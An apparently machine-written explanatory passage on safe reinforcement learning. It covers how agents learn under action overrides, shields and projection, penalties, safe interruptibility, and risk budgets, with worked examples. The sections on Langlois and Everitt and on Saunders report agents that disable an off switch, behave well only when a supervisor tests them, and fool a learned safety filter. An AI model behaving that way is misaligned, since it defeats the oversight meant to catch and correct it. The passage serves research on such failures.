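Crediting the executed action, either alone or along with the overridden one, helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement usually changes the action more, so the agent's policy would have been less likely to choose the executed action. The harm was most obvious with PPO, an *on-policy* algorithm, which assumes that its current policy chose the actions it learns from. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions chosen in other ways.

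A small calculation shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose a basic on-policy agent draws its steering setting from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. After each action, it shifts the mean in proportion to

(action − mean) / 0.5²,

multiplied by how much better the result was than expected. For a typical proposal of +0.5, this factor is 2. If projection executes +1 and the algorithm credits that action, the factor is 4. If random replacement executes −3, it is −12. The agent would practically never have drawn −3 itself, yet that one record has six times the influence of an ordinary one. (PPO limits how much it learns from a single batch of records, so the effect there is less extreme.)

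Krasowski and colleagues recommend using penalties where possible and crediting the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. Some fallback controllers make crediting the executed action impossible. For example, if the agent chooses from a short list of actions and the controller applies a braking force that isn't on the list, the agent has no entry to credit.

### Agents that ignore overrides and agents that avoid them

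Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked what different algorithms learn in the long run when something else can change their actions. They extended the Markov decision process with a function

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this is just π(a | s). They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

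Several definitions of the best policy are equivalent in an ordinary decision process. Langlois and Everitt showed that they are no longer equivalent once something modifies the agent's actions.

If *Q-learning* credits the executed action, the values it learns do not account for overrides. Its target uses the estimated value of the best next action, even if the mechanism would override that action. The estimates converge to the correct values for a world without overrides, provided that the system keeps executing every action in every state. A strict mechanism never executes notch 0, so the estimate for notch 0 may be wrong, but the agent still plans as though it could take notch 0 on the next step. This is how the robot's agent came to value braking at 8.1 in the earlier example.

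*Sarsa* is a similar algorithm that uses the value of one particular next action instead of the best one. If the designer uses the action the agent's policy would choose ("virtual Sarsa"), the agent ignores overrides, as in Q-learning. If the designer uses the action the system actually executes ("empirical Sarsa"), the agent accounts for future overrides but not the current one.

Suppose the mechanism always brakes and the empirical Sarsa agent values notch 0 at 9. At the obstacle, it proposes notch 0 and the robot brakes forever. But one step earlier, the agent correctly predicts that approaching the obstacle will earn 0. If a detour is worth 1, it takes the detour, although it could have turned hard left at the obstacle and earned 8. (For some problems, no policy satisfies both of empirical Sarsa's conditions, so it need not converge.)

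*Evolution strategies* try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward. They make no assumptions about how actions lead to rewards, so they adapt completely to overrides. They can learn to seek states where the mechanism interferes less, or change the policy so that it does not trigger the mechanism.

Jan Leike and colleagues had earlier suggested that on-policy algorithms adapt to overrides and off-policy ones ignore them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores overrides.

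### A supervisor that tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt showed the differences in a small artificial task. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can complete the task honestly for a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality. The reward function has a flaw, and exploiting it earns one more point in either place. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

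Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The last column below gives the average reward that follows from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
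| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only when the supervisor was testing it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these two algorithms get caught every time, which reveals the flaw in the reward function.

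In two further grid-world tests, adapting to overrides was undesirable in one and desirable in the other. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent has disabled its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace many of its actions. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

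Designers can solve this by choosing which action the algorithm credits in each case. If Q-learning credits the agent's proposed action while the agent is drunk, it treats the random movements as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. If it credits the executed action when the supervisor intervenes, it still ignores the off switch. Designers can separate the cases this way only when the modification depends on what the agent's policy does in the current state, so the method would not work for a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

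Agents can also learn to get around the safety mechanism. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which a neural network had learned to block dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the network.

### Safe interruptibility

Langlois and Everitt's result about Q-learning generalises one from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied interruptions in which a fixed policy temporarily takes over from the agent, for instance because a person has pressed a button. Orseau and Armstrong proved that such interruptions do not affect what Q-learning learns in the long run. The interruptions do affect what ordinary Sarsa learns, but the paper gives a modified version, Safe Sarsa, that avoids this.

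Ignoring overrides makes sense when they will stop after training. If a human driver corrects a self-driving car whenever it drifts off the road, and there will be no driver later, the agent should not learn that drifting is harmless. It still needs some way to learn what drifting leads to, such as a simulator. Ignoring overrides also removes the agent's incentive to disable its off switch.

When the mechanism is permanent, an agent that ignores it can lose a lot of reward, like the robot that brakes forever. An agent that adapts can learn to propose hard left, or to steer left before it reaches the obstacle. It could also learn to cover the mechanism's camera, if that were possible and increased its reward. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish between these responses. Designers can forbid covering the camera as an unsafe action, but only if they think of it in advance.

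### Several proposals with the same result

When a policy outputs continuous actions, projection also makes learning harder because it maps several unsafe proposals to the same executed action. These proposals all earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell which of them was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this problem *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

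In the example with two motors, whose power supply can deliver 2 kilowatts, projection turned a proposal of (2, 1) into (1.5, 0.5). It also turns (2.5, 1.5) and (3, 2) into (1.5, 0.5). Suppose the best action is (0.8, 0.6), which is safe, and the return falls by the squared distance from it. An agent proposing (2, 1) ought to reduce the total power. But if it reduces the power of both motors by the same small amount, projection still gives (1.5, 0.5), and the return stays the same.

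The agent can still learn from changes that shift power between the motors. Its proposal moves to (1.6, 1.4), which projection turns into (1.1, 0.9), the best action on the boundary. No small change improves on this, so the agent stops there. It keeps making unsafe proposals and never discovers (0.8, 0.6).

A fixed fallback is worse in this respect because every unsafe proposal in a state has the same result. An agent that makes only unsafe proposals then can't learn which way to change them. Random replacement at least shows how good various safe actions are, although an agent that attributes results only to its proposals can't use this information directly.

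### Part of the environment or part of the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train an agent with projection. Both use an *actor–critic* algorithm, in which one neural network, the actor, proposes actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. Training then shifts the actor's proposals in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

In the first approach, the mechanism is part of the environment, so the critic evaluates proposed actions and has to learn from experience how projection affects them. In the second, the mechanism is part of the policy, so the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the program calculates how each executed action would change if the proposal changed slightly.

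Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same with both approaches. The two approaches are identical at every step for algorithms that draw actions at random from a policy and use a critic that estimates only the value of states, because the critic's estimate doesn't depend on the action.

The approaches differ when the actor outputs a single action for each state. If the mechanism is part of the environment, action aliasing makes the critic flat in some directions. All proposals that lead to (1.5, 0.5) have the same value, so the critic's gradient does not move the actor toward lower total power.

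If the mechanism is part of the policy, the critic knows that less power would be better. At (1.5, 0.5), its estimate rises in the direction (−1.4, +0.2), which mostly means reducing the first motor. The program then multiplies this direction by the matrix that describes how projection responds to small changes:

| | First motor's proposal | Second motor's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First motor's executed power | ½ | −½ |
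| Second motor's executed power | −½ | ½ |

The result is (−0.8, +0.8), which shifts power from the first motor to the second and leaves the total unchanged. The multiplication removes the part that would have made the proposal safer. If the safe set has a corner where two limits meet, the multiplication can remove both parts for a proposal beyond that corner, and the actor then learns nothing.

In practice, this problem affects the first approach less. The critic is a neural network that approximates the true values, and its errors can leave a slight slope where the true values are flat. The second approach calculates the effect of projection exactly, so it always removes that part of the gradient.

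### Correcting the policy gradient

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) developed part of the mathematics for the second approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. They found that Q-learning needs no correction if it attributes the result to the action the agent proposed. Policy-gradient methods that treat projection as part of the policy do need a correction, because their formulas assume that the policy produced the executed action directly.

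For an actor that outputs a single action, the correction is the matrix multiplication above. For a random policy, the difficulty is that many proposals end up at exactly the same point on the boundary. The executed policy therefore has no ordinary probability density there, and there is no general formula for the gradient of its logarithm. Gros and colleagues proved that the following estimate is nevertheless correct on average:

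gradient of the return = E[ A(s, b) · ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where a is the proposal, b is the executed action, and A measures how much better b was than expected. The value comes from the executed action, but the probability comes from the proposal.

This may also help explain why PPO did badly when Krasowski and colleagues credited the executed action. Doing so puts b where the formula requires a. In the bell-curve example, it used −3 instead of the proposed +0.5, so the update was much too large and had the wrong sign.

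### Remedies for action aliasing

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The squared distances for the proposals (2, 1) and (3, 2) are 0.5 and 4.5, so the two no longer earn the same reward, and the agent learns that less power is better. According to Markgraf and colleagues, a 2023 study by Markgraf and Althoff found that such penalties often work better than constant ones or none, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later confirmed this with a real quadrotor.

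A penalty in the reward does not solve the problem when the mechanism is part of the policy, because differentiating through the mechanism still removes the same part of the gradient. Researchers have therefore added the squared distance from the proposed action to the safe set to the actor's loss. This term pushes proposals towards the safe set, but its gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary, and it does not account for penalties at later steps.

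Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the *penalty critic*, that predicts the sum of current and future penalties for each proposed action. An action just inside the boundary of the safe set can lead to unsafe proposals later, so the penalty critic can move the actor's proposals further inside.

They tested all of these methods on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and heating a building cheaply. They trained each version seven times with TD3, whose actor outputs a single action, and with A2C, which samples its actions from a learned distribution. For each remedy, they tried four penalty weights and compared the best results.

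With A2C, the two basic approaches gave identical results, as the theory predicts. With TD3 and no remedy, treating the mechanism as part of the environment was clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs that treated the mechanism as part of the policy failed to converge.

Both remedies for the second approach fixed the convergence problem. On every task, at least one of them matched or beat the first approach with a penalty. The penalty critic was better for balancing and heating, where safety and performance mostly align. The simpler distance term was better among obstacles, where the best route runs close to the limit, so the agent has little reason to move further inside it.

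The second approach took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, and its results were sometimes only equal, so the first approach with a penalty seems a sensible default. The theory also assumes a convex safe set, which means it does not apply to the steering robot.

### Do agents come to rely on being overridden?

An agent that credits its proposals without a penalty may have no reason to stop making unsafe ones. Suppose the mechanism replaces notch 0 with hard left, the best available action. The agent learns that notch 0 is worth 8, the same as hard left. It loses nothing by continuing to propose notch 0 while the mechanism is there, but without the mechanism, the robot hits the obstacle.

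A better replacement rule can therefore increase reliance. When the substitute is notch +1, the value of notch 0 falls to 4 and the agent switches to hard left. When the substitute is hard left, notch 0 and hard left have the same value, so even a small penalty is enough to decide between them.

Noise can give the agent a reason to rely on overrides. Suppose the robot's steering varies evenly by up to half a notch on either side of where the agent aims. The safe settings on the right start at +1, and the return falls steadily from 4 at +1 to 3 at +2. If the agent aims at +1.5, all its proposals are safe and it earns 3.5 on average. If it aims at +0.5, practically all its proposals are unsafe, but projection removes the noise by changing each one to exactly +1, so the agent earns 4.

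In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents come to rely on the safety mechanism. They trained 880 agents using PPO and the off-policy algorithm SAC, varying the type of safety mechanism, the penalties and whether the agent learned about the corrected action. They used ten random seeds for each combination of settings, then tested each trained agent 100 times, both with the mechanism and without it.

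Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training with a safety mechanism always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. The on-policy algorithm benefited more from training with a mechanism than the off-policy one did. Agents learned most easily with mechanisms that check a precomputed safe set and switch to a fallback controller at its edge. The study also tested mechanisms that make the smallest correction, so its result agrees with the difficulties Krasowski and colleagues found with projection.

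Their study also gives a reason to be careful with earlier results. When they tried to replicate published comparisons from the original code, they found that many had put the unprotected agents at a disadvantage. Some of these agents had to learn from a wider range of starting positions, or learn how to carry on after a crash. In other cases, researchers had tuned the settings for only the safe method. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

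Later work also found that performance drops without the mechanism. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that decide both what to do and how long to wait before the next update. Longer waits save communication. With the mechanism and its penalty disabled, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed much further from their targets. The experiment disabled the mechanism and the penalty together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the loss.

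Huang and Ontañón found that agents that train with a mask depend on it too, because the agents never try a masked action. An agent under a replacement rule still proposes unsafe actions, so a penalty can teach it to avoid them.

### What penalties change

In principle, a penalty doesn't have to reduce the best achievable return if the agent can propose the substitute action itself. Instead of proposing notch 0 and having it replaced with hard left, the agent can propose hard left and earn the same reward without a penalty. But if a fallback controller can brake more smoothly than any action on the agent's list, the agent may accept a small penalty to get the smoother braking.

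Noise makes the choice of penalty harder. In the noisy steering example, if the penalty is twice the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action, the agent does best to aim at +1, where half of its proposals are still unsafe. The penalty is very small for proposals just below +1, so it does not outweigh the advantage of staying close to the limit. A constant penalty of 1 per override is enough to make the agent aim at +1.5, where it needs no overrides but earns 3.5 instead of 4.

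A constant penalty has the opposite weakness, because an agent far outside the safe set can't learn from it which way to move. Designers could combine the two, using a distance term to guide the agent towards the safe set and a small constant to discourage it from staying on the edge.

Penalties that are too large can reduce performance. In the pendulum task, Markgraf and colleagues found that larger penalty weights sometimes reduced the return significantly when the mechanism was part of the environment. With A2C, every remedy also slightly reduced the return in the obstacle task. This is probably because A2C's actions are random, so an agent that takes the shortest route past an obstacle will sometimes propose an unsafe action by chance. To avoid the penalty, it has to take a longer route that stays farther from the obstacle.

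Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties can also fail if the agent finds an unintended way to avoid them, such as never going near an obstacle.

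## When the choice of replacement changes the final return

An agent that always proposed notch 0 earned anything from 0 to 8 at the obstacle, depending on the replacement rule. If it trains long enough with the mechanism in place, it can earn 8 under every rule. Oh and colleagues proved a general version of this result in October 2025. Their theorem depends on several conditions, and when one of them fails, the replacement rule can still affect the final return.

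### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that:

- the mechanism is least restrictive, so it always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged;
- the same mechanism stays in place during training and afterwards;
- every run starts in Ω\*, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever;
- the environment's rules do not change over time, and no reward exceeds some fixed size.

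Suppose that, from every state in Ω\*, the agent's policy earns within ε of the highest return any policy could earn under this mechanism. Then, by the theorem, the executed policy is safe and earns within ε of the best safe policy. If training shrinks ε towards zero, the agent ends up losing no return to the mechanism.

The proof has two steps. First, the mechanism outputs only actions in A_safe(s), so the system never leaves Ω\* and every executed policy is safe. An agent under the mechanism therefore can't achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. Second, the mechanism leaves every safe policy unchanged, because such a policy proposes only actions in A_safe(s). The agent can therefore match the best safe policy's return by proposing the same actions.

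The second step relies on the fact that a safe policy never proposes an action outside A_safe(s), because leaving Ω\* always carries some chance of failure. If a policy could leave Ω\* and still be certain never to fail, the states it then visited would be ones from which the system can stay safe forever. But Ω\* already contains every such state, so the policy would not have left it.

Neither step depends on which safe action the mechanism substitutes. Oh and colleagues consider only mechanisms that always give the same output for the same state and proposed action. A mechanism that chose randomly among safe actions would not change the conclusion, since the average value of several safe actions can't exceed the value of the best one.

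The steering example shows the same thing in numbers. The table gives the value of proposing notch 0 if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Replacement for notch 0 | Value of proposing notch 0 | Value of proposing hard left |
|---|---|---|
| Hard left (−3) | 8 | 8 |
| Brake | 7.2 | 8 |
| Random safe action | 4.84 | 8 |
| Nearest safe notch (+1) | 4 | 8 |

Proposing notch 0 is never worth more than 8, so a fully trained agent has no reason to prefer it. The agent earns 8 under all four rules.

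The theorem compares the agent only with safe policies. If the robot could smash through the obstacle for a return of 10, the mechanism would still lower its return by 2. Oh and colleagues also stress that the agent needs no information about the mechanism. The mechanism must still correct its actions throughout training so that the agent learns what its proposals actually lead to.

### If the replacement rule changes during training

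An older argument by Alshiekh and colleagues shows only that learning converges. They treat the environment and the shield together as one larger Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in this one.

For this to work, the agent has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank example, the shield blocks the agent from closing the valve for three seconds after it opens. An agent that sees only the water level can't predict when the shield will do this. If the shield's decisions depend only on the current state of the environment, the agent doesn't need the extra information.

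The combined process must also stay the same over time, so Alshiekh and colleagues require fixed probabilities for the substitutes. Oh and colleagues' theorem has the same requirement.

Changing the replacement rule undermines the proof of convergence but does not lower the best achievable return. If the mechanism switches from substituting the nearest notch to braking, the value of proposing notch 0 rises from 4 to 7.2, while the value of hard left stays at 8, so an agent that already prefers hard left has nothing to relearn. The change is riskier earlier in learning, when the agent is still comparing estimates that keep moving.

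Changing the set of allowed actions is more disruptive because it can remove actions that the agent's best route depends on. This may be why reward dipped when Brorholt and colleagues first updated their adaptive shield.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium with a simulated car that has two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving around a circle faster and closer to the line, and it had to stay inside a square wall.

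They trained agents with SAC and compared two filters. The *rollout filter* simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the proposal if the car could safely slow to a near standstill. The *value filter* used a neural network's estimate of how safe the situation was. Both filters executed the fallback policy's action after rejecting a proposal.

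The first baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run and so cut off all later reward. The second was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains an agent to keep its expected harm below a limit. Each method used five random seeds, with 100,000 training steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The rollout filter allowed no violations in either task. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. In Goal, both filtered agents earned about the same return as unfiltered SAC, and CPO matched them only after much more training. In Circle, the agent with the rollout filter earned a clearly higher return than the others and learned fastest.

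The extra return in Circle must come from better learning, since an unfiltered agent could have driven exactly the same way. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting time on attempts that ended at the wall. In Goal, the direct route often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter could help less.

These results support the claim that a good filter need not reduce return. They provide little evidence about replacement rules, because both filters used the same kind of substitute. The violation counts also cover only training on the task. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as either task took, and it presumably had to fail during some of those steps to learn what to avoid.

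In the water tank experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, Q-learning and Sarsa both reached an optimal policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one. The experiment could not have shown an effect of the replacement rule, because the valve has only two settings and blocking one leaves only one possible replacement.

### When the mechanism blocks safe actions

Real mechanisms often can't verify every safe action. If the robot's mechanism wrongly blocks hard left, the best remaining action is notch +1, and the agent can earn at most 4. Braking first and then taking +1 earns only 3.6.

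The two-step proof still works if the verified safe actions take the place of all safe actions, so a fully trained agent earns 4 under every replacement rule. Blocking safe actions lowers the highest return the agent can earn, but it does not by itself make the final return depend on the replacement rule.

An exception arises when the rule can execute an action that the agent cannot choose itself. Suppose engineers have proved by hand that one rehearsed hard-left manoeuvre is safe and installed it as the fallback, but the automatic check rejects hard left when the agent proposes it. The agent can then earn 8 by proposing notch 0 and letting the mechanism take over, whereas it could earn only 4 if the fallback were braking.

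Zhang and colleagues used a small simulation to measure how much a badly fitted filter hurts performance. A point moves along a line and can speed up or slow down by a limited amount. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward rises as it approaches targets 2 units from the centre, so the best strategy is to wait at the edge of the permitted zone. The exact filter accounts for the limited braking power. The other two filters in the table, one cautious and one loose, assume that the point can change its speed instantly.

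| Filter, in place during training and testing | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −219.40 | 100% |
| Simplified, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Simplified, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The best safe controller scores −219.37, so the agent with the exact filter lost almost nothing, as the theorem predicts. The agent with the cautious filter lost 22, even though it had trained with that filter. With the loose setting, the return was high but the point left the permitted zone in every run, so a high return alone doesn't show that a mechanism is good.

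Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to their own method, but note that the theorem guarantees nothing about their learned filter, which is only approximate.

### A limit on the cost of blocking

Designers rarely know which safe actions their mechanism blocks by mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves a limit on the lost return that depends only on how often a good policy would trigger an override.

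Their method, SAILR, overrides an action if it adds too much risk compared with a fallback policy:

risk(s, a) − risk(s, fallback) > η.

Here risk(s, a) is the estimated chance of eventual failure after taking a and then following the fallback policy, with later failures counting for less. The designers choose a small threshold η. The method is named after an action's *advantage*, the reinforcement learning term for the difference between the action's value and the value of a policy's usual choice.

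The comparison with the fallback matters in states that are already dangerous. Suppose the fallback policy would fail 30% of the time from some state. A mechanism that blocks every action with a risk above 10% might block everything there, even though the fallback it would use instead is no safer. SAILR would allow any action whose risk is at most 30% plus η.

During training, the fallback policy takes over after an override. The learning algorithm treats the override as the end of the run, with a final reward of −1, and ignores what the fallback does next. The return that follows a replacement action therefore does not affect what the agent learns. After training, the agent acts without the safety mechanism.

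Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the discounted probability that some comparison policy, such as the best safe one, would trigger an override at some point. If the trained policy is within ε of the best possible score in the training problem, then

return lost ≤ (1 + 1/(1 − γ)) · P + ε.

The proof compares returns in the real task with scores in the training problem:

1. The trained policy earns at least as much in the real task as it scores in training, because an override in training only takes reward away.
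2. Its training score is at most ε below the comparison policy's training score.
3. The comparison policy's training score falls short of its real return only when it triggers an override. It then loses 1 for the penalty and at most 1/(1 − γ) in later rewards.

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If the best safe policy would trigger an override with probability P = 1%, the trained policy loses at most 0.11 plus ε. But if the mechanism wrongly blocks hard left and the best policy always needs it, P is close to 1 and the limit on the loss is almost as large as the highest possible return.

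The safety guarantee has a similar form. If the threshold η is zero and the risk estimates are exact, the trained policy's risk of failure exceeds the fallback policy's by at most ε. A positive threshold can add as much as η/(1 − γ) to this difference. With γ = 0.99, letting each action add 0.1 percentage points of risk could therefore raise the total risk by as much as 10 percentage points.

Because the agent eventually acts alone, it must first be able to learn to avoid overrides. Every state therefore needs at least one action that the mechanism accepts. Otherwise the agent may learn to head for a state where an override is inevitable, because the rewards along the way outweigh the penalty.

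Wagener and colleagues probably saw this problem with a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, which had to keep one body part within a certain range of heights. A rule that checked only the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe without it. Agents trained with rules that checked several steps ahead stayed safe on their own.

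In the half-cheetah task, SAILR's agents performed about as well as agents trained with CPO and had far fewer violations during training. In a second task, a point robot had to move quickly along a circle that lay partly outside the permitted area. SAILR earned higher returns than the baselines in this task and was safer both during and after training.

### When the agent trained without the mechanism

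The theorem does not cover an agent whose safety mechanism is added only after training, like the robot that learned to drive straight at the obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training agents without the filter's corrections and then switching the filter on. In their version of the Circle task, these agents had an average return of 8.96, compared with 19.20 for agents trained through the filter. Results for the agents trained without corrections also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.21 compared with 0.71.

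The usual method trains the filter and the agent together, so a worse agent could also have led to a worse filter. A further test makes this explanation less likely, because a new agent trained through a finished, frozen filter earned 18.46, almost as much as with the full method.

In the task with the point on a line, the return fell much less, from −220.64 to −230.45. The best behaviour in that task is to wait at the edge of the permitted zone. An agent that pushes outwards will probably end up near the edge because the filter stops it there. A replacement rule can therefore make up for a lack of training when the smallest safe correction happens to suit the task.

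### When training stops too early

A "fully trained" agent is close to optimal in every state, including states it seldom visits. The convergence proof assumes that the agent keeps trying all the relevant actions. In practice, training ends after a limited number of steps, and by then the replacement rule has influenced which states the agent has seen.

In theory, an agent that submits a single unpenalised proposal can learn the same best path as one that submits a ranked list. In the 15 × 9 grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the single-proposal agent did not learn that path, most likely because it had not explored enough. Exploration was even more limited for the vehicles that the fallback kept pushing back from the first gate, since they had no experience of what lay behind it.

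Overrides can also help an agent explore. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in grid worlds where an agent could slip into lava or get caught by an opponent. In the lava task, shielded agents reached a high reward early in training. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. In the task with the opponent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape reliably, and its reward stayed low.

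A shield seems to speed up learning when the agent would otherwise spend most of its time failing, but it slows learning when its replacement actions keep returning the agent to the same place. Two replacement rules that allow the same maximum return in theory can therefore produce agents with very different returns after the same amount of training.

### When the agent keeps exploring

Many agents go on choosing some actions at random so that they can keep learning. Suppose the robot's agent has learned that hard left is best and proposes it nine times out of ten, but still proposes notch 0 one time in ten. With braking as the substitute, its return is

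V = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.9V,

which gives V ≈ 7.91. The same calculation for the other rules gives the returns below. The last column is the loss from a single override, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, multiplied by the probability of 0.1.

| Replacement | Return | Return lost | 0.1 × loss per override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left (−3) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 7.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Random safe action | 7.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
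| Nearest safe notch (+1) | 7.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Braking earned nothing when the agent always proposed notch 0, but it is now the best rule after hard left. The robot loses only one step by braking, because the agent will almost certainly turn hard left next. Steering to +1 is irreversible, so the robot loses 4 every time.

The last two columns nearly match because this agent acts almost optimally after the replacement, as recovery regret assumes. Recovery regret is therefore a good guide to choosing a rule for a well-trained agent.

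The replacement rule affects only part of the return lost to exploration. Suppose that one time in ten the agent instead picks uniformly at random among all eight options. Only three of these are unsafe, so the mechanism overrides fewer than 4% of the agent's proposals. The return is 7.80 if the replacement is always hard left, 7.76 if it is braking and 7.65 if it is always +1. Even with the best rule, the agent loses 0.20 through safe but poor actions, which the mechanism does not override.

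If designers switch exploration off after training, the agent proposes hard left every time and all the rules earn 8 again.

### When safety is a risk budget

In the theorem, an action is safe only if it has no chance of failure. Designers may instead accept a small probability of failure over the whole run, as they do with RECREG.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B. Each junction has a shortcut, which leads to a crash 10% of the time, and a detour, which is always safe. The designers accept a total crash risk of 5%. The returns below already account for crashes.

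| Junction | Return from the shortcut | Return from the detour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 |

An agent that takes the shortcut at only one junction, either A or B, has a total risk of 5%, which is acceptable. But if the mechanism allows both shortcuts, it also allows an agent that takes both, whose total risk is 10%. The mechanism can't use a single run to tell these agents apart, because the run doesn't show what the agent would have done at the other junction.

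*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses an example of this kind to prove that no shield can both guarantee the risk limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. The second step of the proof by Oh and colleagues therefore fails, because it depends on the shield leaving every safe policy unchanged.

In the example, a mechanism that blocks both shortcuts limits the average return to 4. Allowing only the shortcut at B raises this maximum to 5, and allowing only the one at A raises it to 7. The last two mechanisms are equally safe, but allowing both shortcuts would exceed the risk limit. The designers need to know the rewards to see that allowing the shortcut at A is better. With a risk budget, if they compute the set of allowed actions without considering return, they can no longer be sure that it permits the best acceptable policy.

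Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by letting the agent decide how to spend the budget. They add a number to each state, the *safety level*, which is the highest probability of failure that the agent may still run from there. At every step, the agent chooses an action and a safety level for each state that might follow. Its choice must meet two conditions:

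- The average of the next safety levels, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current level.
- No state may have a safety level below the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from it.

The robot starts with a level of 5%. It can assign 10% to junction A and 0% to junction B, because these average 5%. It may then take the shortcut at A but not at B, and it earns 7.

These conditions keep the total risk within the budget. The average safety level can never rise, and a state where the robot has crashed must have a level of 100% because failure is already certain. If the probability of a crash were above 5%, the average level would be above 5% too.

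Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy in this larger problem is optimal among all policies that respect the budget, if the program has the exact lowest achievable risks. If it has only upper estimates, the return approaches the best possible value as the estimates improve, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

The safety level also reflects the agent's earlier actions, so the same action in the same place may be acceptable after a cautious start but not after a risky one. Once the level is included in the state, each state again has one fixed set of allowed actions. The two-step proof then works as before, so a fully trained agent should earn the same return whichever allowed action the mechanism substitutes.

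When an agent with a risk budget still triggers overrides, the choice of replacement also affects which risks it can take later. If the mechanism substitutes an action with a 3% risk when a risk-free one was available, it uses up part of the budget that the agent could have used for a valuable shortcut later. The most cautious replacement may earn less reward immediately but leave the agent more freedom afterwards.

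Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method in six simulated environments, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. Their agents stayed within the limits throughout training and achieved higher returns than agents trained with two standard methods for limiting expected harm. But they took longer to learn than unprotected agents, especially in two tasks where the direct route to the goal led past lava. The unprotected agents learned that route almost immediately, while the protected ones had to find a safer route.

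The delay is partly due to the larger problem, which probably also hurt this method's performance in the earlier comparison with RECREG, where it was called ProbShield.
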